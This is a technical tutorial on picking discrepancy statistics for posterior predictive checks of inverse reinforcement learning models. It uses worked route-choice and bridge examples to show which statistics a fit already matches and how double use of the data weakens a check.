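# Choosing discrepancy statistics for posterior predictive checks of inverse reinforcement learning models

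## What a posterior predictive check asks of an inverse reinforcement learning model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it seems to pursue. The agent may be a taxi driver choosing streets or a person showing a robot how to do a job. Researchers use the inferred reward to predict what the agent will do next or to train a machine to behave similarly. A posterior predictive check is a general method for judging whether a fitted model could plausibly have produced the data. The analyst simulates new data sets from the fitted model, computes one number from each, and checks whether the same number computed from the real data looks typical of the simulated ones. This number is called the discrepancy statistic. Most of the difficulty is in choosing it, because some statistics will look typical however wrong the model is.

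### From behaviour to reward

A series of choices is usually described as a Markov decision process. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the starting state, and transition probabilities for the state that follows each action. The definition also includes a numerical reward for each step, a time limit, and a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. For a driver, the states might be road segments and the actions the turns at each junction. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One run through the process, such as one trip, is a trajectory, written τ.

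Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises a known reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from trajectories. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes IRL as learning the hidden objectives behind demonstrated behaviour, and traces the name to work by Russell in 1998.

Many IRL methods make the problem manageable by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are quantities the analyst thinks the agent cares about, such as steps taken, tolls paid or left turns. The totals of these features along a trajectory τ are its feature counts, f(τ), and the trajectory's total reward is θ·f(τ), where θ is the list of unknown weights. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled Pittsburgh taxi drivers with 22 such counts, including the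 miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

People don't always take the best route, so the model also needs a rule for how choices vary. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average feature counts as the data. Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no preference beyond matching those averages. When each action has a certain outcome, it has a simple form:

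p(τ | θ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

Here Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as probable, and trajectories with equal reward are equally probable. Gleave and Toyer derive the same form for deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state. They warn against using it for random transitions, where it can imply an agent that seeks out risky shortcuts.

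In a constructed example of a fit, drivers make 100 trips between the same two points. The four possible routes are a direct route of 4 steps, a river route of 6, a main-road route of 6, and a long route of 8. The analyst lets the reward depend only on length, so f(τ) is the number of steps and θ is a single number. The observed mean length is 5.4 steps.

The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the θ that makes the observed trips most probable. Ziebart and colleagues show that the slope of the log-likelihood is the observed average feature counts minus the model's, so the two are equal at the fitted θ. Let x = exp(2θ) be the factor by which two extra steps multiply a route's probability. The four routes then have weights 1, x, x and x², which sum to (1 + x)². With p = x/(1 + x), their probabilities are (1 − p)², p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and p². The extra length, counted in units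 of two steps, is therefore binomial with n = 2, as if two coin flips each added two steps with probability p. The model's mean length is 4 + 4p. Setting this to 5.4 gives p = 0.35, or θ of about −0.31 per step.

| Route | Steps | Observed trips | Fitted probability | Expected trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 50 | 0.4225 | 42.25 |
| River | 6 | 28 | 0.2275 | 22.75 |
| Road | 6 | 2 | 0.2275 | 22.75 |
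| Long | 8 | 20 | 0.1225 | 12.25 |

The fitted mean length is exactly right. The expected number of trips along the road is about 23, though, and the drivers made 2.

### Why the comparison is of behaviour

The analyst cannot compare the estimate of −0.31 with the true reward, because nobody observes the true reward. More data would not fully solve this problem. Ziebart and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and Gleave and Toyer call the problem underconstrained. Some differences between candidate rewards are harmless, such as a change of scale, which never alters the optimal policy. Others alter the policy only in states that the demonstrations never reached. The analyst does have a record of trips, though, and the fitted model can produce trips to compare with it.

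IRL papers often test their models against behaviour by ranking one model against another. In the taxi study, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.30% for an action-based model and 72.38% for a model that picked the fastest route. Its average log probability for withheld trips was −6.85, against −7.91 for the action-based model. These results are good evidence that the maximum-entropy model was the better one, but they don't show whether −6.85 is a normal score for trips generated by that model. If its simulated trips typically scored −5, the maximum-entropy model would still be a poor description of taxi drivers.

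Comparing predicted with observed behaviour tests the model's rule for choosing as well as its reward. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally rewarding paths from A to B. Their own model gives each path a third of the trips. In the rival action-based model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with the reward of the best route that follows. That model splits the probability at each turn, so it gives one path half the trips and the other two a quarter each. Two analysts could therefore agree on the reward and still predict different traffic.

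### The check, step by step

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, credit Guttman with introducing the idea of posterior predictive checks in 1967. They credit Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, with the formal Bayesian definition. None of the three works is about IRL, but the method needs only a model that can generate data and a posterior distribution for its parameters.

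The posterior, p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ), is the distribution over reward weights θ obtained by combining a prior with the observed trajectories D. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) credits this Bayesian form of IRL to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007 and describes sampling from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each θ in proportion to its posterior probability. An approximation like this is usually necessary because the posterior generally has no analytic solution, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

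Given a posterior and a statistic T, the check goes as follows:

1. Draw one value of θ from the posterior.
2. Solve for the policy that this θ implies.
3. Simulate as many trajectories as there are in the observed data, from the same starts. The result is one replicated data set.
4. Compute T on the replicated data set.
5. Repeat with fresh draws, perhaps a thousand times, and locate the observed T among the simulated values.

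In the four-route example the second step is trivial because the formula gives the route probabilities directly. With 100 trips and a fairly flat prior, the posterior for p centres near 0.35 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If one draw is p = 0.32, the route probabilities are 0.4624, 0.2176, 0.2176 and 0.1024, and 100 random trips drawn with them make one replicated data set. The next draw of p will differ slightly, and so will the probabilities.

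On a real road network there are too many routes to list, and the second step takes most of the work. Gleave and Toyer describe the standard method, soft value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the trip. Without discounting, it computes for each state s and action a

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the expected value of V at the next state

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions

and the policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The analyst has to run this again for every draw of θ. Fortunately the simulated trajectories are reusable. As Gelman and colleagues observe, one set of replications serves for as many statistics as the analyst cares to try.

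The third step involves an unstated decision about what to hold fixed. Gelman and colleagues define a replication as the data that would appear if the same experiment were repeated tomorrow with the same parameters and any auxiliary quantities the analyst chooses to keep, such as the sample size. For taxi trips, the natural choice is to keep each trip's origin and destination and let only the route vary. Otherwise, a difference in T might only reflect a different mix of origins and destinations.

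### The p-value and its plug-in version

The usual summary of the fifth step is the posterior predictive p-value, the probability that a replicated data set has a statistic at least as large as the observed one:

p-value = P(T(D_rep) ≥ T(D) | D) = ∫ P(T(D_rep) ≥ T(D) | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

In practice, the posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose discrepancy statistic T is at least as large as the observed T. A share near 0 or 1 is a sign of misfit, because the observed T is then higher or lower, respectively, than nearly all the simulated values. A thousand simulated data sets are enough for most purposes, since they estimate a true value of 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.007.

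Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, interprets the posterior predictive p-value literally, as the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the observed data, but says he prefers graphs. This probability is not a classical p-value. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, stress that the same data are used to fit and test the model, which can make a wrong model hard to reject.

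Many IRL analyses have no posterior. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL was hard to scale and that researchers had only demonstrated it in fairly simple environments, whereas methods based on maximum causal entropy, which yield a single best θ, had scaled to high-dimensional control tasks. An analyst with only that estimate can still simulate from it, but this is a plug-in check, which treats θ as known, and its result can differ from that of a posterior predictive check. For example, Gelman and colleagues fitted death rates for insured people aged 35 to 64, assuming that the rates rise with age at an increasing pace. They measured misfit by the smallest chi-squared distance between the deaths and any permitted set of rates. When they simulated from the maximum-likelihood rates, 16% of the replications fitted at least as badly as the real data, compared with 10% when they drew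 the rates from the posterior. The maximum-likelihood rates lay on the edge of what the assumption allowed, so data simulated from them violated the assumption more often, which made the real data look less unusual.

Averaging the posterior draws and simulating once from the average is also unreliable. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports Choi and Kim's 2011 result that the posterior mean can be a reward whose optimal policy is inconsistent with the observed behaviour.

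Gelman and colleagues extended Rubin's version to allow statistics that also depend on the parameters. The analyst computes T(D, θ) and T(D_rep, θ) at each draw of θ and counts how often the second is at least as large as the first. In IRL, T could be the log probability of the trips under the drawn θ, or the distance between route counts and their expected values at that θ. Using the drawn θ avoids having to find a new best fit for every replicated data set. For the death rates, the chi-squared distance at the drawn rates gave a p-value of 6.3%, so the p-value depends on the statistic even when the data set and model are fixed.

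### Which statistic?

*Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the documentation for the statistical software Stan, gives a simple example in which the same model and data pass or fail a check depending on the statistic. The data are counts with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. The model is a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation must equal the square root of its mean, here about 2.2. The p-value is 0.49 when the statistic is the mean, which shows no sign of misfit, but zero when the statistic is the standard deviation, because no replicated data set was as spread out as the real one.

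The four routes pose the same problem. Mean length will not reveal a misfit, because the fit already matches the model's mean to the observed one. The number of trips along the road is a far more promising statistic, but it is easy to choose here because a table lists every route. The Pittsburgh network had over 300,000 road segments, too many for an analyst to spot a neglected road by eye. Trip lengths in the example also vary more than the fit implies, with 30 trips of 6 steps where it predicts 45.5. A count of trips along the road would not distinguish this extra spread from a simple dislike of the road. The check therefore needs statistics that would reveal each of these faults to an analyst who does not already know where to look.

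## Rule out the statistics that the fit already matches

Mean trip length is a useless statistic in the four-route example because the fit already matches it. With a linear maximum-entropy reward, the fit matches the mean of every feature in the reward. Checking one of these averages is vacuous, meaning the result is the same whether or not the model is right. An analyst should therefore work out which averages the fit matches before choosing a discrepancy statistic. Some fitting methods match these averages only approximately, though, and a few kinds of error can still show up in them.

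### Why the averages agree

When each action has a certain outcome, the log probability of a trip is θ·f(τ) − log Z(θ). If f̄ stands for the average feature counts of the observed trips, the average log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = θ·f̄ − log Z(θ)

The slope of the first term is f̄. In the second term, differentiating each exp(θ·f(τ)) in the sum Z(θ) multiplies it by f(τ). This gives

∇ log Z(θ) = Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ) = Σ f(τ) p(τ | θ) = E_θ[f]

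which is the feature expectation under the model. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore

∇ℓ(θ) = f̄ − E_θ[f]

and it is zero only where the observed and expected feature counts agree. Differentiating again gives minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts. The log-likelihood therefore never curves upwards, and any point with zero slope is a maximum.

In the four-route example, θ = 0 makes all the routes equally probable, with a mean length of 6 steps. The slope there is 5.4 − 6 = −0.6, so the optimiser lowers θ, which reduces the mean length until it reaches 5.4 at a θ of about −0.31. The model can't match the observed mean exactly only when that mean is at an extreme. If all 100 drivers had taken the direct route, the observed mean would be 4, and the model could only approach it as θ fell without limit.

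### Why the p-value comes out near 0.5

The model matches the observed feature counts at the best-fitting θ, but a posterior predictive check simulates from many values of θ. With a flat prior, the replicated data sets still have the observed feature counts on average, at any sample size. The posterior density is then proportional to exp(nℓ(θ)), where n is the number of trips, so its slope is n(f̄ − E_θ[f]) times the density. Since the density falls to zero in both directions, its slope integrates to zero, and the posterior average of E_θ[f] is therefore exactly f̄.

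The p-value also depends on the shape of the distribution around that average. In a large sample, the posterior for θ is roughly normal with covariance Σ⁻¹/n, where Σ is the covariance matrix of a single trip's feature counts. A small change in θ moves E_θ[f] by Σ times that change, so uncertainty about θ gives E_θ[f] a covariance of Σ/n. Sampling variation among the n simulated trips adds another Σ/n. The replicated averages are therefore roughly normal, with centre f̄ and covariance 2Σ/n. About half lie above the observed value, so the p-value is about 0.5.

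The example can be calculated exactly. The 100 trips amount to 200 coin flips, 70 of which added two steps, and a flat prior on θ gives p a Beta(70, 130) posterior. The replicated mean lengths average 5.4 with a standard deviation of 0.19, and the p-value is 0.51. It is slightly over a half because about 4% of replications tie with the observed mean, and ties count as "at least as large".

The argument above does not assume that the model is right. If 65 drivers had taken the direct route and 35 the long one, their mean length would still be 5.4 steps, so the posterior, the replicated data and the p-value of 0.51 would not change. But the expected number of 6-step trips under the fitted model is 45.5, and these drivers made none, an outcome with a probability of about 4 in 10²⁷ under that model. A data set with 30 direct trips and 70 along the river would also pass the check.

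The average log probability of the trips is also uninformative. At the fitted θ it equals θ·f̄ − log Z(θ), which depends on the data only through f̄. It is −1.29 per trip for the original 100 trips and for the 65 and 35, and trips simulated at that θ also average −1.29. The Pittsburgh score of −6.85 doesn't have this problem because Ziebart and colleagues computed it on trips held out from the fit. Total reward at the fitted weights also matches, because it is a weighted sum of the features, and so does any ratio of two matched averages, such as tolls per step over the whole data set.

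Evans (2007), in *Comment*, a reply to a paper on checking hierarchical models, gives a general way to identify which part of the data can test the model. Evans describes double use of data as comparing the fitted model with the same aspect of the data that determined the fit. To avoid this, he splits the data into a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that contains all the information in the data about the parameters, and a remainder. He uses the sufficient statistic to estimate the parameters and check the prior, and the remainder to check the model.

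For maximum-entropy IRL with deterministic transitions, the total feature counts are sufficient for θ. Given the total length of the 100 trips, the model makes every list of 100 routes with that total equally probable, whatever θ is. Evidence against the model can only come from which of these lists the drivers produced. For instance, only a tiny minority of the lists have just 2 trips along the road and 28 along the river.

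### What each reward design matches

Whether a statistic is informative depends on the reward. The number of trips along the road is a good statistic when the reward uses only length. If the analyst adds an indicator for the road to the reward and refits, the expected number of trips along it under the new model will be exactly 2, so the statistic is no longer informative.

Indicators like this are common. In *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015) point out that when a feature is always 0 or 1, its count is the number of times a trajectory visits states with that feature. They write the expected feature counts as Σ ρ(s) φ(s), where ρ(s) is the expected number of visits to state s and φ(s) is the state's features. A model fitted with one indicator per state therefore matches ρ(s) for every state. It also matches the average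 of any quantity that adds up over the states visited, even if that quantity is not in the reward. Mean path length is an example, because it is the expected total number of visits, and mean fuel use would be another if each road segment uses a fixed amount.

A fit with a less detailed reward can match statistics that are not in its list of features. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) modelled taxi trips in Porto with 14 indicators for a road's number of lanes, type, speed limit and toll status, each multiplied by the length of the segment. Total distance is not one of the 14, but an exact fit still matches its mean, because every segment has exactly one road type and so the metres driven on the different types add up to the distance of the trip.

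| Reward design | Averages that the fit matches | Examples of what it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| A cost per step | Path length | Which streets drivers use |
| Metres on each type of road | Metres on each type, and total distance if every road has one type | Which road of a given type drivers use |
| One indicator per state | Visits to each state, path length, and anything that adds up over states | The order of visits, and which states occur together in a trip |
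| One indicator per state and action | How often drivers take each action in each state, and all the averages in the row above | Whether a choice depends on earlier choices |
| Any of these, discounted | The discounted totals | The undiscounted totals |
| Any of these, with a penalty or an informative prior | None exactly | All of them, by an amount that depends on the penalty or prior |

The table assumes that outcomes are deterministic and, except in its last row, that the model was fitted by maximum likelihood. All its entries are averages over the whole data set, so a model can match them and still be wrong about how a feature varies between trips, or about its average in a subgroup such as morning trips.

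Discounting weakens the result only slightly. With a discount factor γ, a step at time t adds γᵗ to the count instead of 1, and the fit matches these discounted counts. If γ is 0.9, routes of 4, 6 and 8 steps have discounted lengths of 3.44, 4.69 and 5.70. The original 100 trips have an average discounted length of 4.26. A model with trip probabilities proportional to the exponential of discounted reward matches that average, and its mean undiscounted length is 5.37 steps. For the 65 direct and 35 long trips, the fitted mean is 5.31. Both fitted means differ from the observed 5.4, but by less than half a standard deviation of the replicated means, so checking mean length is still nearly useless.

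A penalty on the weights has a similar effect. Audiffren and colleagues, for example, penalise rewards that score similar trajectories very differently. At the maximum of a penalised likelihood, the slope of the log-likelihood equals the slope of the penalty instead of zero, so some gap remains between observed and expected counts. The size of the gap depends on the strength of the penalty.

Some IRL papers compare the features of single predicted routes, and the matching result doesn't apply to this comparison. Snoswell and colleagues report a "feature distance" between the most likely path under the model and the path the driver took. In the four-route example, the most likely route is always the direct one, at 4 steps, so the average distance is 1.4 steps even when the model is correct. The feature distance is useful for ranking models, but using it as a check would require comparing it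 with its values in replicated data, as with any other statistic.

### Random transitions

When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the maximum causal entropy model replaces the simple trajectory formula, and maximum likelihood no longer matches feature counts exactly. With the Q and V of soft value iteration, the log probability of a trajectory is the sum of Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) over its steps, plus terms without θ. Each Q is the reward of the step plus the expected V at the next state. Adding and subtracting the V of the state that actually came next makes most of the V terms cancel in pairs, which leaves

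log p(τ | θ) = θ·f(τ) − V(s₀) − Σ { V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(Sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ] } + constant

The sum in braces measures the luck of the transitions, or how much better the states reached were than the agent could have expected. The slope of V(s) is F(s), the feature counts that the model expects from state s to the end of the trip. Setting the average slope of the log-likelihood to zero therefore gives

f̄ = average of F(s₀) + average of Σ { F(sₜ₊₁) − E[F(Sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ] }

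If outcomes are deterministic, the last term is zero and the match is exact. If they are random, each part of the term averages zero as long as the assumed transition probabilities are right, however the agent chooses its actions. In a sample of n trips, the term's typical size is proportional to 1/√n. Gleave and Toyer carry out the same cancellation for the demonstrator's full distribution of trajectories. They warn that it does not hold for a finite sample but consider it a reasonable approximation for a large one.

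A new junction shows the size of the effect. Drivers there can take a road, which is 5 steps, or a bridge, which is 4 steps if open and 8 if closed. The bridge is closed half the time, and drivers only find out when they reach it. Out of 100 drivers, 70 take the road and 30 take the bridge, and 18 of those 30 find it closed. The observed mean trip length is 5.42 steps. The reward again depends only on length.

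| Fitting method | Share taking the bridge | Mean length of simulated trips |
|---|---|---|
| Observed data | 0.30 | 5.42 |
| Causal entropy, maximum likelihood | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| Causal entropy, feature matching | 0.42 | 5.42 |
| Trajectory formula, simulating from the formula | 0.49 | 5.42 |
| Trajectory formula, simulating with the real bridge | 0.49 | 5.49 |

The maximum likelihood fit depends only on the drivers' choices, so it reproduces the share who took the bridge. Its mean route length is 0.12 steps too short because three more drivers than expected found the bridge closed, and each took 4 extra steps.

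The second method is the algorithm in Gleave and Toyer's primer, which adjusts θ by the difference between observed and expected feature counts and so stops only when they agree. On a finite sample, this is not quite maximum likelihood. The algorithm matches the observed mean length by overpredicting how many drivers cross the bridge, so the drivers' bad luck appears in the fit as a weaker dislike of long trips, with a θ of −0.32 instead of −0.85.

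The trajectory formula in the last two rows multiplies exp(θ·f(τ)) by the transition probabilities. Snoswell and colleagues show that, among all distributions over trajectories that match the observed feature counts, this one is closest to the distribution given by the transition probabilities alone. It therefore matches the counts exactly, even with random transitions, but it does so by letting the reward change the probabilities of random outcomes. In the bridge example, the bridge is closed in only 46% of its simulated crossings. When its policy is run with the real closure rate of 50%, the feature counts no longer match.

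An analyst needs to know which fitting method the software uses. A maximum-likelihood fit to the bridge data already matches the share of drivers on the bridge, so checking that share tests nothing, and mean length is only a weak test of the assumed closure rate. Feature matching matches mean length instead, which leaves the share on the bridge as the informative statistic.

### Other likelihoods and neural rewards

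Many Bayesian IRL methods use a different choice rule from maximum entropy IRL. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces it to Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where α sets how reliably the person picks better actions and Q*(s, a) is the expected reward from taking a and then acting optimally. The soft Q in maximum entropy IRL instead allows for the same variation in later choices as in the current one.

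The V terms no longer cancel, because the value that enters Q* at one step no longer normalises the choice at the next. With a linear reward, the slope of Q*(s, a) with respect to the reward weights is the feature counts that would follow if the driver took a and then acted optimally. Maximum likelihood makes the average of these hypothetical counts over the actions that drivers took equal the model's average over actions in the same states. The counts for whole trips needn't agree, since real drivers don't act optimally afterwards.

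Whether they agree can depend on the layout of the roads. Suppose the first junction in the four-route example separates the direct and long routes from the river and main-road routes, and a second junction separates the routes within each pair. With α = 1, the best fit to the original 100 trips has a mean length of 5.34 steps. If each of two successive junctions instead offers a choice between a short branch and one with two extra steps, the fitted mean is exactly 5.4. The gap of 0.06 in the first layout is only about a third of the standard deviation of the replicated means under the maximum-entropy fit. A feature check can therefore reveal something about this kind of model, but probably not much.

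A neural network can replace the linear reward in the maximum-entropy model. Gleave and Toyer say that this loses the original justification by feature matching, although it still seems to work well in practice. In the limit of a large sample the condition for a maximum becomes

average over observed trips of Σ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) = average over the model's trips of Σ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)

where ∇r is the slope of the reward with respect to the network's weights. If the last layer is linear, the slope for each of its weights is the output of one unit in the layer before. The fit then matches the average totals of these learned features, which are rarely quantities that an analyst would think to check. Tolls or left turns need not match unless the learned features can reproduce them.

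The fit often matches mean path length too. A linear last layer usually includes a constant, which adds the same amount to the reward of every step. The derivative of each step's reward with respect to this constant is 1, so training until the objective's gradient is zero makes the average number of steps the same in the model's paths as in the demonstrations. The match is inexact if researchers stop training early or penalise the network's weights, as they often do.

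### What a feature check can still catch

Feature checks are worth running as tests of the fitting procedure, as long as the simulated trips don't rely on the approximations used in fitting. The simplest fault they can detect is an optimiser that stopped too soon. In *Comparative Analysis of Human Movement Prediction*, Suzuki (2018) plotted the difference in feature counts during the training of a pedestrian model as a sign of convergence, then judged the model's predictions by the correlation between its state visitation and 100 test trips.

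A convergence plot can look perfect when the expected counts are wrong. According to Snoswell and colleagues, the algorithms that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 and 2010 only approximate the feature expectations when transitions are random, which Ziebart confirmed to them. They tested the algorithms on FrozenLake, a small grid of slippery ice, using 50 demonstrations and 50 repeats. They measured how much value, under the true reward, is lost by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The average loss was 55.2 for the exact algorithm, and 634.0 and 596.7 for the two earlier ones. An optimiser using the approximate expectations stops when they agree with the data, so only separately simulated trips would show that the expectations are wrong.

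The same test catches coding errors. The gradient that Snoswell and colleagues print discounts the observed counts but not the model's counts. If an analyst implemented it as printed with γ = 0.9, the mean route length under the four-route model would be 4.26 steps instead of 5.4.

In large problems, the normalising constant Z(θ) is another source of error. When there are too many trajectories to sum over, guided cost learning estimates the model's feature counts from trajectories drawn from a distribution that is easier to sample, weighting each by exp(θ·f(τ)) divided by its probability of being drawn. If this distribution never produces the long route in the example, the estimated feature counts cover only the other three routes. They match the observed 5.4 steps at θ = 0.08, which implies that drivers slightly prefer longer trips. Simulating from all four routes with this θ gives a mean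 of 6.15 steps, so the check fails. Gleave and Toyer note that the original version of guided cost learning draws partly from an approximation to the demonstrator's trajectories, which makes such a large omission less likely.

A strong prior can also keep the model from matching the observed counts. Suppose an analyst's prior for θ in the four-route example is normal with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.1, perhaps based on an earlier study of drivers in a hurry. The posterior then centres near −0.57, and the replicated mean lengths centre on about 5.0 steps with a standard deviation of 0.15. The observed mean of 5.4 has a p-value below 0.01. The prior causes this mismatch, since a model with a flat prior would have matched the mean.

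Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, distinguish these two faults. The likelihood is wrong if no parameter value fits the data well, and there is a prior-data conflict if the prior puts all its mass in the tails of the likelihood. They describe a check by Evans and Moshonov that compares the sufficient statistic with its prior predictive distribution, which is simulated by drawing θ from the prior and then generating data. For the analyst's prior, this distribution centres on 4.48 steps, and the observed mean is more than seven standard deviations above that. In the posterior predictive check the gap was under three standard deviations, because the data had already moved θ more than halfway to its best-fitting value. An analyst who suspects the prior should therefore use the prior predictive check. This check isn't available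 with a flat prior that has infinite total mass, and Evans regards choosing such a prior as asserting that no conflict can arise.

Wrong transition probabilities are harder to detect this way. If 24 of the 30 drivers on the bridge had found it closed, the observed mean length would be 5.66 steps. Maximum likelihood would still give 5.30, and because the replicated means have a standard deviation of about 0.13, the p-value would be below 0.01. But feature matching would hide the error by raising the predicted share of drivers on the bridge to 66%. An error in a deterministic map also goes unnoticed if the analyst uses the same map for fitting and simulation. Where the data record the outcomes, testing the transition probabilities directly is better, here by comparing the 24 closures in 30 attempts with the assumed half.

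## Work out how much double use of the data weakens each candidate

Fitting the model matches only a few averages exactly, but it also moves the model's predictions for most other statistics towards their observed values. For example, the share of trips on the long route is not a feature in the four-route model, yet fitting moves the predicted share part of the way towards the observed one. A posterior predictive check then compares the observed share with data simulated from the fitted model, so a misfit looks smaller than it is. The size of this effect differs between statistics, and an analyst can calculate it in advance from the R² of a regression of each statistic on the fitted features.

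### Why fitting hides part of a gap

Suppose the four-route model is right and p is 0.35, so about 12 drivers in 100 should take the long route. In one sample, by chance, 22 do. The extra long trips raise the mean length, which raises the fitted p, and the model's prediction rises by about 5 long trips on average. The check then shows a gap of about 5 trips instead of 10. If 10 drivers switch from the road to the river by chance instead, the mean length and the fitted model stay the same, so the check shows the full gap of 10.

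For the general case, let t(τ) be the value of the statistic on one trip, such as 1 for the long route and 0 for any other. T is the average of t(τ) over n trips, and σ² is the variance of t(τ) under the model. A linear regression on the feature counts splits t(τ) into a part that they predict and a remainder e(τ) that is uncorrelated with them:

t(τ) = μ + β·(f(τ) − E[f]) + e(τ)

R² is the share of σ² that the feature counts explain, so e(τ) has variance σ²(1 − R²). Averaging over the observed trips gives

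T_obs = μ + β·(f̄ − E[f]) + ē

The fit moves the model's feature expectation from E[f] to f̄. A small change in θ moves this expectation by Σ, the covariance matrix of the feature counts, times that change, and it moves the expected t by the covariance of t with f times that change. The ratio of these two effects is the regression coefficient β, so the fitted prediction is

T_fit = μ + β·(f̄ − E[f])

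The difference T_obs − T_fit is therefore ē, which has variance σ²(1 − R²)/n.

T varies more than this across the replicated data sets. At a given θ, its variance across simulated samples is σ²/n. Uncertainty about θ also gives the feature expectation a posterior covariance of Σ/n, which adds σ²R²/n to the variance of T. The total is σ²(1 + R²)/n.

An analyst who divides the gap by the standard deviation of the replicated values gets a z-score. Under a correct model this z-score should have a standard deviation of 1, but it actually has

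√((1 − R²)/(1 + R²))

*Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* (Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura, 2000) proves a more general version for any statistic that is roughly normal in large samples, using the statistic's covariance with the score, the slope of the log-likelihood. The paper is not about IRL, but in maximum-entropy IRL with deterministic transitions the score of a trip is f(τ) − E[f], so the paper's formula reduces to the regression on feature counts. *P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) shows that the same variances hold exactly, at any sample size, in a linear regression with known error variance and a flat prior.

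The table shows how this affects a two-sided check at a nominal 5% level, which rejects the model when the z-score is beyond ±1.96. The fourth column gives the chance of detecting a fault that a calibrated check would detect 80% of the time. The last column gives the ordinary p-value that corresponds to a calibrated p-value of 0.05.

| R² | Standard deviation of z | False-alarm rate | Chance of detection | Ordinary p-value equivalent to 0.05 |
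|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% | 80% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.6% | 66% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.07% | 28% | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | Practically none | Practically none | 0.65 |

The same effect that lowers the check's false-alarm rate also makes it miss real faults. More data can make up for this if R² is below 1. To detect the same fault 80% of the time, the ordinary check needs about 2.3 times as many trips as a calibrated one at an R² of 0.5, and about 11 times as many at 0.9. At an R² of 1, no amount of data helps, because the fit matches the statistic exactly.

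R² can be large even for an ordinary model and statistic. Robins and colleagues consider a normal model for 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made to estimate the speed of light. A natural statistic for spotting outliers is the 5th percentile of the measurements. Although the fit estimates only a mean and a variance, their formulas give this percentile an R² of 0.53. A one-sided check at the 5% level would then raise a false alarm in about 0.16% of data sets.

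### The long route and its alternatives

In the four-route example, 20% of drivers took the long route and the fitted model predicts 12.25%. The variance σ² is 0.1225 × 0.8775, or 0.107. The regression on trip length gives R² = 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.52 at p = 0.35.

The replicated shares have a standard deviation of √(0.107 × 1.52/100) = 0.040. The gap of 0.0775 therefore has a z-score of 1.92 and a two-sided p-value of 0.055, so the model narrowly passes. But if the model is correct, the gap has a standard deviation of only √(0.107 × 0.48/100) = 0.023. Dividing the gap by this standard deviation gives a z-score of 3.41 and a p-value of about 0.0007, which is strong evidence against the model.

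These p-values use the normal approximation, which is rough at this sample size. Exact calculations, which allow for ties and the skewed distribution of the counts, give about 0.10 for the ordinary check and about 0.001 for the corrected one, so the contrast between them remains. The exact value for the corrected check comes from counting how many lists of 100 routes with the same total length have at least 20 long trips.

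The same calculation works for the other candidates:

| Statistic | Observed | Fitted | R² | Ordinary z | Ordinary p | Corrected z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the direct route | 0.50 | 0.4225 | 0.79 | 1.17 | 0.24 | 3.41 |
| Share on the long route | 0.20 | 0.1225 | 0.52 | 1.92 | 0.055 | 3.41 |
| Share of trips with 6 steps | 0.30 | 0.455 | 0.17 | −2.88 | 0.004 | −3.41 |
| Share on the road | 0.02 | 0.2275 | 0.06 | −4.81 | Below 0.0001 | −5.10 |
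| River share minus road share | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 3.85 | 0.0001 | 3.85 |

The top three statistics contain exactly the same evidence. Because the fit matches mean length, each additional trip on the long route must come with one more on the direct route and two fewer trips of 6 steps. The three corrected z-scores are therefore the same size, but the ordinary p-values range from 0.004 to 0.24, purely because the fit adapts to some of these shares more than to others. An analyst who checked only the direct route's share would have seen no sign of a problem.

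River minus road has an R² of zero because the model gives the two routes equal probability whatever θ is. Statistics like this are worth looking for and easy to construct. Any comparison between two things that are equivalent under the reward has an expected value of zero at every θ, so the fit cannot adapt to it.

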